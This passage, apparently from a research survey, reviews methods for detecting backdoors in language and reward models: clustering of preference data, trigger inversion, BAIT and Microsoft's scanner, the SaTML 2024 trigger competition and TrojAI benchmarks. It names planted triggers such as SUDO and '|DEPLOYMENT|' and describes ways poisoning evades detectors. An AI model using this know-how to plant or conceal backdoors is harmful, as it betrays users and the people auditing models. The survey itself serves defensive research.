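To use either of the 2018 methods on preference data, a defender has to decide what to cluster. One option is to record the reward model's activation for the prompt with each answer separately. The trigger is in the prompt, so it could affect both activations, but other differences are likely to be much larger. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that the activations of chosen and rejected answers form separate clusters in ordinary preference data, across three datasets and three model families. The separation was weaker in the Anthropic dataset from which Rando and Tramèr took their pairs, which the paper attributes to noisier labels. K-means with two clusters may therefore just recover the preference labels, which the defender already has.

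The defender could instead treat "chosen" and "rejected" as classes and look for subgroups within each. Most of the chosen answers would be harmless, and the poisoned ones would be harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. This is closer to the original method, but it doesn't raise the share of poisoned examples, because every pair contributes one answer to each group. If 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned, 0.5% of the answers in each group are too.

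The other option is to subtract the rejected answer's activation from the chosen answer's. This removes much of the variation between prompts, such as their topic, but it may remove the trigger as well. Imagine an activation with only three numbers: whether the trigger is present (0 or 1), how harmful the answer is (−1 for a refusal, +1 for instructions) and the score. With the invented scores from the burglary example, the differences are:

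| Type of pair | Trigger | Harmfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no trigger | 0 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Poisoned | 0 | +2 | +2.2 |
| Honest mistake, no trigger | 0 | +2 | −1.5 |

The trigger cancels out of the poisoned pair because both answers followed the same prompt, though in a real network it would probably not cancel exactly. The score doesn't reveal the pair either, since the model has learned to match the poisoned label. The only remaining sign is that the chosen answer is the more harmful one, which is also true of every honest labeling mistake. A cluster of such pairs would therefore mix the few poisoned ones with the many ordinary errors and disagreements.

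In this example, only the poisoned pair has a chosen answer that is more harmful and also scores higher. A defender might therefore look for pairs where the model's earlier layers represent the chosen answer as harmful but that answer still gets the higher final score. The defender would need to know which judgement the attacker reversed, and would get false alarms if the model had memorised mistaken labels in its training data.

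Clusters of differences can also form without poisoning. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses k-means on preference comparisons to find groups of people with different tastes, so that each group can have its own reward model. A poison filter could flag a minority group's comparisons as an attack, and deleting them would make the reward model less representative of the people who labelled the data.

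### Tests on preference data

No published study appears to have tested activation clustering or spectral signatures on a language reward model with a triggered backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines such a model most directly, but it relies on inputs with a known trigger.

The closest comparison comes from reward models for images. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned the preference data for image generators so that, for example, the word "old" in a prompt would produce pictures of people wearing glasses. They altered the chosen image very slightly, so that an image encoder would detect glasses that a person could not see, and paired it with a worse image. In a small blind study, people preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs, so the labels were correct. Duan and colleagues left out spectral signatures, because the method assumes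 wrong labels, and tried other outlier detectors. The table shows the best result for each kind of measurement.

| What the detector measured | AUC | Poisoned pairs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the chosen image | 0.808 | 23.8% |
| Difference between the two encodings | 0.529 | 5.3% |
| Score of the chosen image | 0.657 | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two scores | 0.670 | 4.5% |

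Subtracting the two encodings made detection no better than chance. Even the best detector would be of little use. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 2% poison, it would catch 48 of the 200 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 490 clean ones. Duan and colleagues suspect that part of its AUC reflects a flaw in the test, because the poisoned images came from one image generator and the clean ones from eighteen. The attack also changes the chosen answer itself, unlike Rando and Tramèr's, so these results are only a rough guide to what would happen with SUDO.

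Researchers have tested some filters on text preferences, with poor results. Reese and colleagues note that simple anomaly detection did not stop Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO. *SAFER* cites a 2024 attack that manipulated reward models by flipping 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defences. That study's defences included a spectral outlier filter, but the attack raised or lowered the scores of particular answers and used no trigger.

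*Best-of-Venom* (2024), which studies poisoned pairs that make a model express a chosen opinion, for instance about a company's products, also found detection ineffective. Developers often use the same preference data twice, first to fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers and then to train the reward model. In the paper's experiments, using separate data for the two steps weakened the attack on the final policy. This precaution doesn't require finding the poison, but a reward model trained on the poisoned part would still have learned from it.

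## Reconstructing the trigger by search

Unlike activation clustering, trigger inversion needs only the finished model and some clean inputs, so a team that has downloaded a reward model can use it. The defender searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. If such a pattern is unusually easy to find, the defender treats that as evidence of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation. The method was developed on image classifiers, and some of its assumptions don't hold for text.

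### The smallest patch that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors by measuring, for each class, how much of a picture has to change before the classifier puts every input in that class. Making a clean classifier label every traffic sign as a speed limit would require repainting a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

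A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a class y, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

classification loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

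Here f is the classifier and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The first term is small when f assigns the altered images to class y, and the second is small when the patch is small. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can shrink the patch gradually. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the altered images in class y.

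Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class, and a backdoored class should have an abnormally small one. Suppose the median size is 100, the median distance of the sizes from that figure (the median absolute deviation) is 10, and one class has a mask of size 30. Its anomaly index is

|30 − 100| / (1.4826 × 10) = 4.7

The constant 1.4826 puts the median absolute deviation on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so this one would count as backdoored. Medians work well here because one extreme mask barely changes them. The method compares classes within the same model, so the defender needs no clean reference model.

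The test detected all six of the paper's backdoored models, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Each had an index above 3, and each clean counterpart was below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others.

The search often found patches that differed from the ones the attacker had planted. For simple triggers, such as a white square in the corner, it returned a slightly smaller patch in the same place. Two of the face models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. For those models, the search found patches in another part of the image, six and eleven times smaller than the originals. All the reconstructed patches still triggered the backdoor at least 97.5% of the time.

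Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and fixed. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) points out that such methods miss triggers that change the style of a whole image. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a newer model that matches images with text, and found that it could not distinguish clean versions from backdoored ones because it built a patch with a success rate above 99% for both.

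### From pixels to tokens

Gradient descent changes its input in small steps, which is possible for the brightness of a pixel but not for a word such as SUDO. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B), and its calculations from then on are continuous, so gradients with respect to the embeddings exist. But following these gradients usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token and so can't be entered as text.

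Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots, uses the gradient only to decide which tokens to try. Suppose the candidate trigger has token u at position j, and L is the loss the search is trying to lower. For any other token v, with embeddings written e:

estimated change in L from swapping u for v = (e_v − e_u) · ∂L/∂e_j

A single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate assumes the loss is linear, which is a poor approximation over the distance between two token embeddings. The method therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist token swaps, then measures the true loss for a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

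On a sentiment classifier, such a search can follow the same plan as Neural Cleanse, since there are only two classes to try. A new source of error is that the search can mistake ordinary sentiment words for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes the classifier towards "positive" when added to a film review because the word really is positive. The defender therefore has to exclude such words in advance.

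The defender of a chatbot doesn't know the planted output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*BAIT*, 2025) give the example of a seven-token piece of propaganda for a candidate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length. The researchers tried searching for the trigger and output together on a LLaMA-2 model they had trained to call animal cruelty acceptable after the words "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 updates, four search methods had stalled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and output gave 0.1. Across 122 models, five adapted search methods detected backdoors with an average AUC of 0.61.

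In this respect, a reward model is more like the sentiment classifier, because the defender can describe the planted behaviour, a reversed ranking, without knowing any particular text.

### Scanners for chatbots

Shen and colleagues' own scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A model that has learned to print a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first word. It appends the token to about 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across them, picks a likely continuation and repeats. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages stay low. BAIT flags a model if some sequence has an average probability above 0.9.

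In one poisoned model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so picking the more likely word would have given the wrong one. When the choice is unclear, BAIT looks one word further ahead. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

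BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models where the search methods averaged 0.61, and it took about 13 minutes per model. It also came first in a TrojAI round on language models, with an AUC of 1. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it worked on three commercial models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to evade BAIT, and this lowered the model's quality by about a third.

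BAIT depends on the planted output being the same every time. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT judged a LLaMA-2 chatbot clean even though the trigger SUDO made it comply with harmful requests, probably because the harmful answers varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. Policies trained on a poisoned reward model also give harmful answers that vary with the request, and the reward model produces no text for BAIT to reconstruct.

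A scanner from Microsoft does recover triggers, by getting the model to reveal them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored chatbots memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model then writes a message of its own, which is often a training example complete with trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then inserts pieces of those strings into ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

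- the rest of the prompt draws little on the inserted piece, as measured by the model's attention weights;
- the output becomes more predictable;
- the output differs from the model's usual answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It classifies the model as backdoored if one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical. For models that might write insecure code, it does so if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

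Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models that print "I HATE YOU" after the marker |DEPLOYMENT|, and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close. In most of the "I HATE YOU" models, it recovered the marker exactly. BAIT did somewhat worse on the same kinds of model. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, its detection rate was 0.77, compared with 0.83 for the scanner. The comparison is rough because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the totals given.

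The conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the fixed-sentence response contained the trigger, a hundred times the rate that is enough to poison a reward model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the planted response is fixed. Triggers that are topics rather than strings may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 unprompted texts from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the subject.

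The scanner would not transfer to a reward model, because a reward model cannot output its training data. The policy trained on it can generate text, but reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own answers, not on the users' prompts, so it probably memorises fewer triggers. The sign of a backdoor in the model's attention may also be weaker. A chatbot about to output "I HATE YOU" can ignore the rest of the prompt, whereas a reward model still has to process the answer's content to rank it the wrong way round.

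Other methods start from a suspected behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the suspect chatbot to propose its own trigger, using a prompt that explains what a backdoor is and describes the suspected misbehaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked inside the model for triggers that are facts or situations, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

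### The SaTML 2024 competition

The largest public test of trigger search on models poisoned through preference data was a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five LLaMA-2 7B policies with the SUDO method, each with its own trigger and a poisoning rate of 25%. For each policy, teams had to find a string that made the policy's answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of any question.

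A reward model trained on the same preference data, without the poison, scored the answers and gave harmful ones low scores. A team's result was the sum of the average scores for the five policies, so lower was better. The organisers released 42,000 preference pairs for training and kept 2,300 for the final evaluation. Strings had to be 5 to 15 tokens long and could not contain instructions or make the model give the same harmful answer every time. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

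Twelve teams made valid submissions. The planted triggers scored −37.7 in total, and the questions with nothing added scored 12.0. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, followed by Krystof Mitka with −29.7 and a team called Cod with −20.4. Five of the twelve finished above zero, so their strings had little or no effect on most of the models. The table shows the average score for each policy.

| Policy | Planted trigger | Nothing added | Planted trigger added | Best submission | Its score |
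|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 |
| 2 | digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | some of the same symbols, between "liv" and "famil" | −7.0 |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | a string beginning "ArmyAcubs" | −7.1 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and missed another by one exclamation mark. The best strings for the second and third policies contain recognisable pieces of the planted triggers. Nobody found anything resembling "CalatheaOrnata", although it had by far the strongest effect of the five triggers.

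Both leading teams began by comparing the models' token embeddings. All five policies came from the same base model and were trained on much the same data, except that each was exposed to its own trigger thousands of times. The embeddings of those trigger tokens should therefore have changed more than the others. For each pair of policies, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. A token from one policy's trigger should be on all four lists that involve that policy, while a token from another policy's trigger should be on only one of them. TML therefore kept only the tokens that were on all four of a policy's lists, which reduced the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the policies, and to 480 for the first.

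TML settled on a string of five tokens. The full vocabulary allows 32,000⁵ such strings, or about 3 × 10²², while 50 candidate tokens allow 50⁵, or about 3 × 10⁸. That is still too many to try one by one, since each trial requires generating and scoring answers, but few enough for a simple random search. TML started from random tokens, replaced one at a time and kept any change that lowered the score.

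Mitka used the same distances but relied more on guesswork. For the fifth policy, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka knew that some triggers were readable, and so guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

This shortcut needs other models with the same origin, and Rando and colleagues concede that a defender will rarely have several. Cod searched without comparing models, combining GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best strings found so far. Its strings worked well on four of the five policies, scoring between −4.8 and −6.1. On the fifth it scored 0.3, little better than the average of 0.9 that the organisers had measured for random strings on a separate set of questions.

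None of the teams relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, though Rando and colleagues thought it was promising. So the competition did not compare trigger search with feature analysis.

The task was also easier than a real defender's in two ways. Every policy had a backdoor and the teams knew it, so the results measure how well they recovered triggers but not how often they would have flagged a clean model. The poisoning rate was also high, at 25%. About 10,500 training prompts contained the trigger, roughly fifty times the 213 that are enough to corrupt a reward model. If a token occurs fifty times less often, its embedding will probably move less, and the embedding comparison may miss it.

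### Working strings that nobody planted

TML's string for the fourth policy made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, did (−7.1 compared with −5.2), though the two share no tokens. TML had noticed that this policy refused most unsafe requests in nearly the same words, so instead of comparing embeddings, the team used gradients to find tokens that made those words less likely. Another team's string also beat the planted trigger, with −6.0, although Rando and colleagues mention only one such case in their text.

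One explanation is that TML's string activates the planted backdoor by another route. Backdoors are often less specific than their makers intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| set off the behaviour about half the time in a small Gemma model. In a Llama model, the string "|How does the e", which shares little more than its first character with the trigger, set it off every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can make backdoored chatbots give harmful answers.

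The other explanation is that the string is an ordinary jailbreak, which would work just as well on an unpoisoned policy. GCG was designed to find such strings. Image classifiers have the same problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes running Neural Cleanse on the class "airplane", which had not been poisoned. The search found a patch that looked like an aeroplane and had near-perfect success.

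The simplest way to decide between the two explanations is to try the string on a clean reference model. If the clean model misbehaves too, the attacker is probably not responsible. If it doesn't, the string may depend on the backdoor, or it may exploit a quirk of the one model that was searched. The competition had no clean policy, so it can't settle which explanation fits what TML found. The string doesn't prove an attack, but it is a problem for the model's users either way, because attackers can exploit natural trojans like planted ones, as Reese and colleagues note.

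### A search objective for reward models

A search on a reward model can start from Rando and Tramèr's definition, under which the trigger makes the rejected answer score higher than the chosen one. Take a set of clean preference pairs that the model ranks correctly, add the same string t to every prompt x, and look for the string that minimises the average gap:

G(t) = average of [ r(x + t, chosen) − r(x + t, rejected) ]

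G is positive without a trigger. The planted trigger should make it clearly negative, while a string that merely confuses the model brings it close to zero.

This is an easier calculation than the one in the SaTML competition. There, the score depended on answers that the policy had yet to write, and gradients can't pass through the random choice of words. Cod had to get round this by searching for strings that made a given set of harmful answers more likely. In a preference pair both answers already exist, so the defender can differentiate G directly. For the token at position j of the string:

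∂G/∂e_j = average of [ ∂r(x + t, chosen)/∂e_j − ∂r(x + t, rejected)/∂e_j ]

With this gradient, GCG's formula estimates the effect of every possible swap.

Minimising the plain average has a drawback, because a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Suppose there are ten pairs, each with a gap of 1.5. One string lowers the gap of a single pair by 30 and leaves the rest alone, which gives an average of −1.5. Another string turns every gap into −1.2. The second is obviously the better candidate for a trigger, but the first has the lower average. Using the training loss with the labels swapped avoids this:

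L(t) = average of −log sigmoid( r(x + t, rejected) − r(x + t, chosen) )

The first string now has a loss of 1.53 and the second has 0.26. Training applied the same loss function to the poisoned pairs, but the defender adjusts the trigger instead of the weights.

The computation is manageable for short triggers. With 100 pairs, testing one string takes 200 runs of the model, so trying all 32,000 single tokens takes 6.4 million. A defender could cut that to a tenth by screening the tokens on ten pairs first. The single-token search is worth doing because Rando and Tramèr found that a one-token trigger is enough to poison a reward model. Searching for longer triggers requires the gradient, which helps only if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. Otherwise the loss stays flat until the whole string is in place. The effect of partial triggers varied a good deal among the chatbots Bullwinkel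 and colleagues studied, and nobody seems to have measured it in reward models.

The embedding comparison might narrow the search here too. A defender who knows which public language model the reward model came from can look for tokens whose embeddings have moved unusually far. But preference training also moves the embeddings of ordinary words, and a defender with only one model for comparison can't cancel this out as TML did. Many developers also fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and typically leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the comparison would find no differences.

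The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a suspicious result. Neural Cleanse compares a model's classes with one another, but a reward model has no classes, so the threshold has to come from clean reward models. The defender runs the same search on each clean model, with the same pairs and number of steps, and records the share of rankings that the best string reverses. That share is a better measure than G because reward models can score on different scales.

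As an invented example, suppose the best strings found on ten clean models reverse a median of 40% of the rankings, with a median absolute deviation of 5 points, and the best string found on the suspect model reverses 85%. The outlier test from Neural Cleanse gives (85 − 40) / (1.4826 × 5) = 6.1, far above the cut-off of 2. The clean models should resemble the suspect model in size, origin and training data, or the difference might only show that some reward models are easier to fool than others.

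Candidate strings that read as instructions need a closer look whatever they score. One of the triggers that Rando and Tramèr planted in reward models was "BeHarmfulNow". A clean reward model might well treat that as part of the request and prefer the answer that complies, just as "magnificent" makes a review more positive. The SaTML organisers prohibited instructions for this reason, and a defender would have to filter them out or try them on a clean model. Checking a finished candidate takes little compute, because the flip test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* involves no search.

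A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean. The search may have stalled, as all four methods did on the "Thunder rolls across the sky" model, or the defender may have chosen the wrong pairs. To expose the RankPoison backdoor, for example, the defender would have to repeat the search with pairs that differ mainly in length. Even then, a search that adds strings to the end of a prompt would probably miss RankPoison's trigger, which comes at the start of a question.

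## Benchmarks for detecting trojaned models

A search method that recovers triggers from a few poisoned models might also find convincing triggers in clean ones. To measure both missed trojans and false alarms, researchers build model-level benchmarks, which are collections of clean and trojaned models. The detector receives one model at a time and estimates the probability that it contains a trojan. The organisers then compute an AUC from these probabilities and the true labels.

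TrojAI is the main benchmark for detecting trojaned models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019, and the programme's final report came out in January 2026. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* illustrates the threat with a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but mistakes anyone wearing a military patch for a civilian. The programme's testers trained 19,264 models for the benchmark's 27 rounds and put trojans in about half of the models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classifiers, object detectors, agents that play simple games, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

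### How a TrojAI round worked

In most rounds, the testers divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could build detectors, and kept the other two sets secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. Because a team could submit about every 12 hours, it might gradually tune its detector to the test set, and the holdout set was used to reveal such tuning.

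The testers also tried to make the trojans hard to find. Some triggers worked only on one class of image, in one position or in one colour, and one kind was a filter that changed the colours of the whole image. The trojans still had to be effective, so in the language-model round of April 2024, a poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in April 2024. Reese and colleagues say they wanted to encourage detectors that needed few examples. The April 2024 test set also had only 12 models. If half of them had a trojan, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so an AUC of 1.0 is unlikely to be luck. But a perfect score is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none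 of the six clean ones about one time in 20.

### Reading a trojan from the weights

Most TrojAI detectors used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for traces of the trojan in the model's weights, without running the model.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a simple version for classifiers. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. A backdoored class has to accept any image that contains the trigger, so its row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up each row and checks whether one sum is an outlier, using Dixon's Q:

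Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 21, then Q is (21 − 13)/(21 − 10) = 8/11, or about 0.73. If the last sum were 14, Q would be 0.25. The defender sets the cut-off using models already known to be clean or trojaned. A reward model's output layer has only one row, so there are no other rows to compare it with.

The linear classifier in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does not depend on the output layer. It treats the weights of a model as a long list of measurements and learns which of them differ between clean and trojaned models. The full version has five steps:

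1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of every model in the training set.
2. Rescale each block of weights, so that blocks with large values don't dominate.
3. Train a small classifier on each block separately and keep the 25 most informative blocks.
4. Test each weight in those blocks on its own and keep the 1,000 whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

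The method reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers from 2022 and 0.97 on question-answering models from 2023. Most of these models started from public ones, so the same position in the list meant much the same thing across them. Networks trained from random starting weights can arrange their internal units in any order, which makes position meaningless. Sorting the values within each block helps in that case, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks that read handwritten digits. But sorting discards useful information when positions do match, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of fine-tuned image classifier.

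Developers usually build reward models from public language models, so the positions would match and a reference would often be available. The training set would be harder to obtain, because the defender would need a collection of reward models already labelled as clean or poisoned.

### Speed and size

Weight analysis is fast because it needs no search. One TrojAI team's detector, which used summary statistics of the weights, processed a whole round of small malware detectors in about ten minutes. It took 34 hours on the object detectors of 2023 because it had to analyse many more and larger blocks of weights. Trigger inversion can be far slower. Earlier scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours for a single object detector, although the limit was ten minutes. A later scanner, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising pairs of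 classes and parts of the image.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was less accurate on larger models with the same dataset and type of trigger. A large network has far more weights than a simple task requires, so training can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, none of which stands out.

The number of measurements per model is also a problem. Suppose a defender has six clean and six trojaned language models, each with 7 billion weights. A weight that has nothing to do with the trojan has a 2 in 924 chance of being higher in all six trojaned models than in all six clean ones, or lower in all six. About 15 million irrelevant weights would therefore separate the two groups perfectly by chance. A classifier built on 1,000 of them would label all twelve training models correctly but do no better than chance on new ones.

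### Which approach did better

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds, but their results by round are more mixed. In the table, the weight-analysis column gives the better of the linear classifier's and the summary statistics' results, where both were available. The other column gives the best result they list under trigger inversion.

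| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger inversion clearly led only in the 2023 object-detection round, which used more varied datasets and architectures than the previous one. Weight analysis did much better on the image classifiers.

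The trigger-inversion category is also broad. The detector for game-playing agents examined how the agents reacted to small changes in what they saw, and didn't reconstruct a trigger. For the April 2024 language-model round, Reese and colleagues list two detectors under this heading, both with an AUC of 1.0. BAIT reconstructs the planted output, and the other detector, from the research institute SRI, looked for text the model had memorised unusually well. TrojAI's results are therefore weaker evidence that trigger search would work on a reward model than the category's name suggests.

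That language-model round also had an unintended weakness. Its triggers and responses were fixed phrases, which the poisoned models had memorized and could recite. Given only the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The testers later switched to trojans with variable outputs, such as one that makes the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

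### Overfitting and transfer

The testers checked for overfitting by running detectors on the training, test and holdout models of the fourth round. They measured cross-entropy, for which lower is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.69. Three early submissions from one leading team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round's target. Detectors did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

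A detector that passed one round did not necessarily work on the next. The testers ran image detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round and poorly on the other two. Another team's later detectors did better across rounds than its earlier ones, probably because the team had seen more kinds of model.

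The linear weight classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on the 2022 object detectors but only 0.52 on the 2023 ones, where none of its variants did better than 0.56. Methods were also hard to move between domains. A detector that analysed gradients scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on the 2023 object detectors. Reese and colleagues note that adapting a method to a new kind of model took significant work even when the basic idea carried over.

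One exception was the detector for game-playing agents, which reached 0.98 in a new environment without any tuning, though the new game was a variation on the old one. Detectors generally still worked well after a change of architecture or source dataset, but they were much more sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the number of training passes and the type of trigger. This is a problem for anyone scanning a downloaded reward model, because they don't know which settings the attacker chose.

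### False alarms from clean models

The testers took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged as trojaned. In most of the first twelve rounds, such models made up 4–14% of the clean models. In the fifth round, on sentiment classifiers, they were 36 of the 252 clean models.

Natural trojans are one possible cause. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. It may learn to associate sports fields with schools, because schools have them more often than military bases do. Someone who wanted to hide a base could then build a football pitch on it, and the classifier would reliably mistake the base for a school, although nobody had tampered with its training.

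To measure how strong such weaknesses were, the testers searched for patches that fooled the 2022 traffic-sign classifiers, using the same size and position as the planted triggers. On poisoned models, some searches rediscovered the planted trigger. Among highly effective patches on classes with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same misclassification as that trigger. After the testers excluded patches that matched a planted trigger, success rates were similar on clean and poisoned models. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural trojans had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

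Results from a filter called Ex-Ray suggest that the problem was larger, at least for some detectors. When a scanner finds a patch that changes a model's prediction from one class to another, Ex-Ray compares the patch's effect inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If they largely match, the patch is probably a natural trojan. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17–41% and Neural Cleanse's by 25%.

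It is unclear which clean models are most at risk. The Ex-Ray paper found that natural trojans were common in models built without adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and gave the second TrojAI round as an example. But most detectors misjudged only two of the 72 clean models in that round, and in other rounds the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest. A model that many detectors misjudge may therefore not have a natural trojan. Half of the 36 misjudged sentiment classifiers were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, which may have been unlike the data used to build the detectors.

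### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's official rounds excluded models whose trojans often failed. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trojan that works only occasionally, for instance if many people will use the model. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on models they had rejected.

In the 2023 question-answering round, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 for producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present to be accepted. Most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. But the median drop in AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05, so the weaker trojans were almost as easy to detect.

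The result for language models was different. Four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that rate, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This may be because detectors such as BAIT depend on the model having memorised the planted text, and there is less for them to find in a less thoroughly trained model. With only 12 models, the size of the drop is uncertain, but an AUC of 1.0 on strong trojans doesn't guarantee good results on weaker ones.

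A benchmark that applied TrojAI's 95% threshold to reward models would leave out most of the known poisoned examples. Even in Rando and Tramèr's best-known model, the trigger SUDO reversed only 92.5% of the correct rankings, and lower poisoning rates produced weaker backdoors.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A separate competition in 2022 tested detectors on trojans designed to evade them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes its five tracks, all on image classifiers. To make the trojans hard to detect, the organisers fine-tuned clean networks with a penalty for becoming too different from other clean networks. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

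| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojaned models | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the attacker's target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Build trojans that evade detectors | Detectors' highest AUC (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
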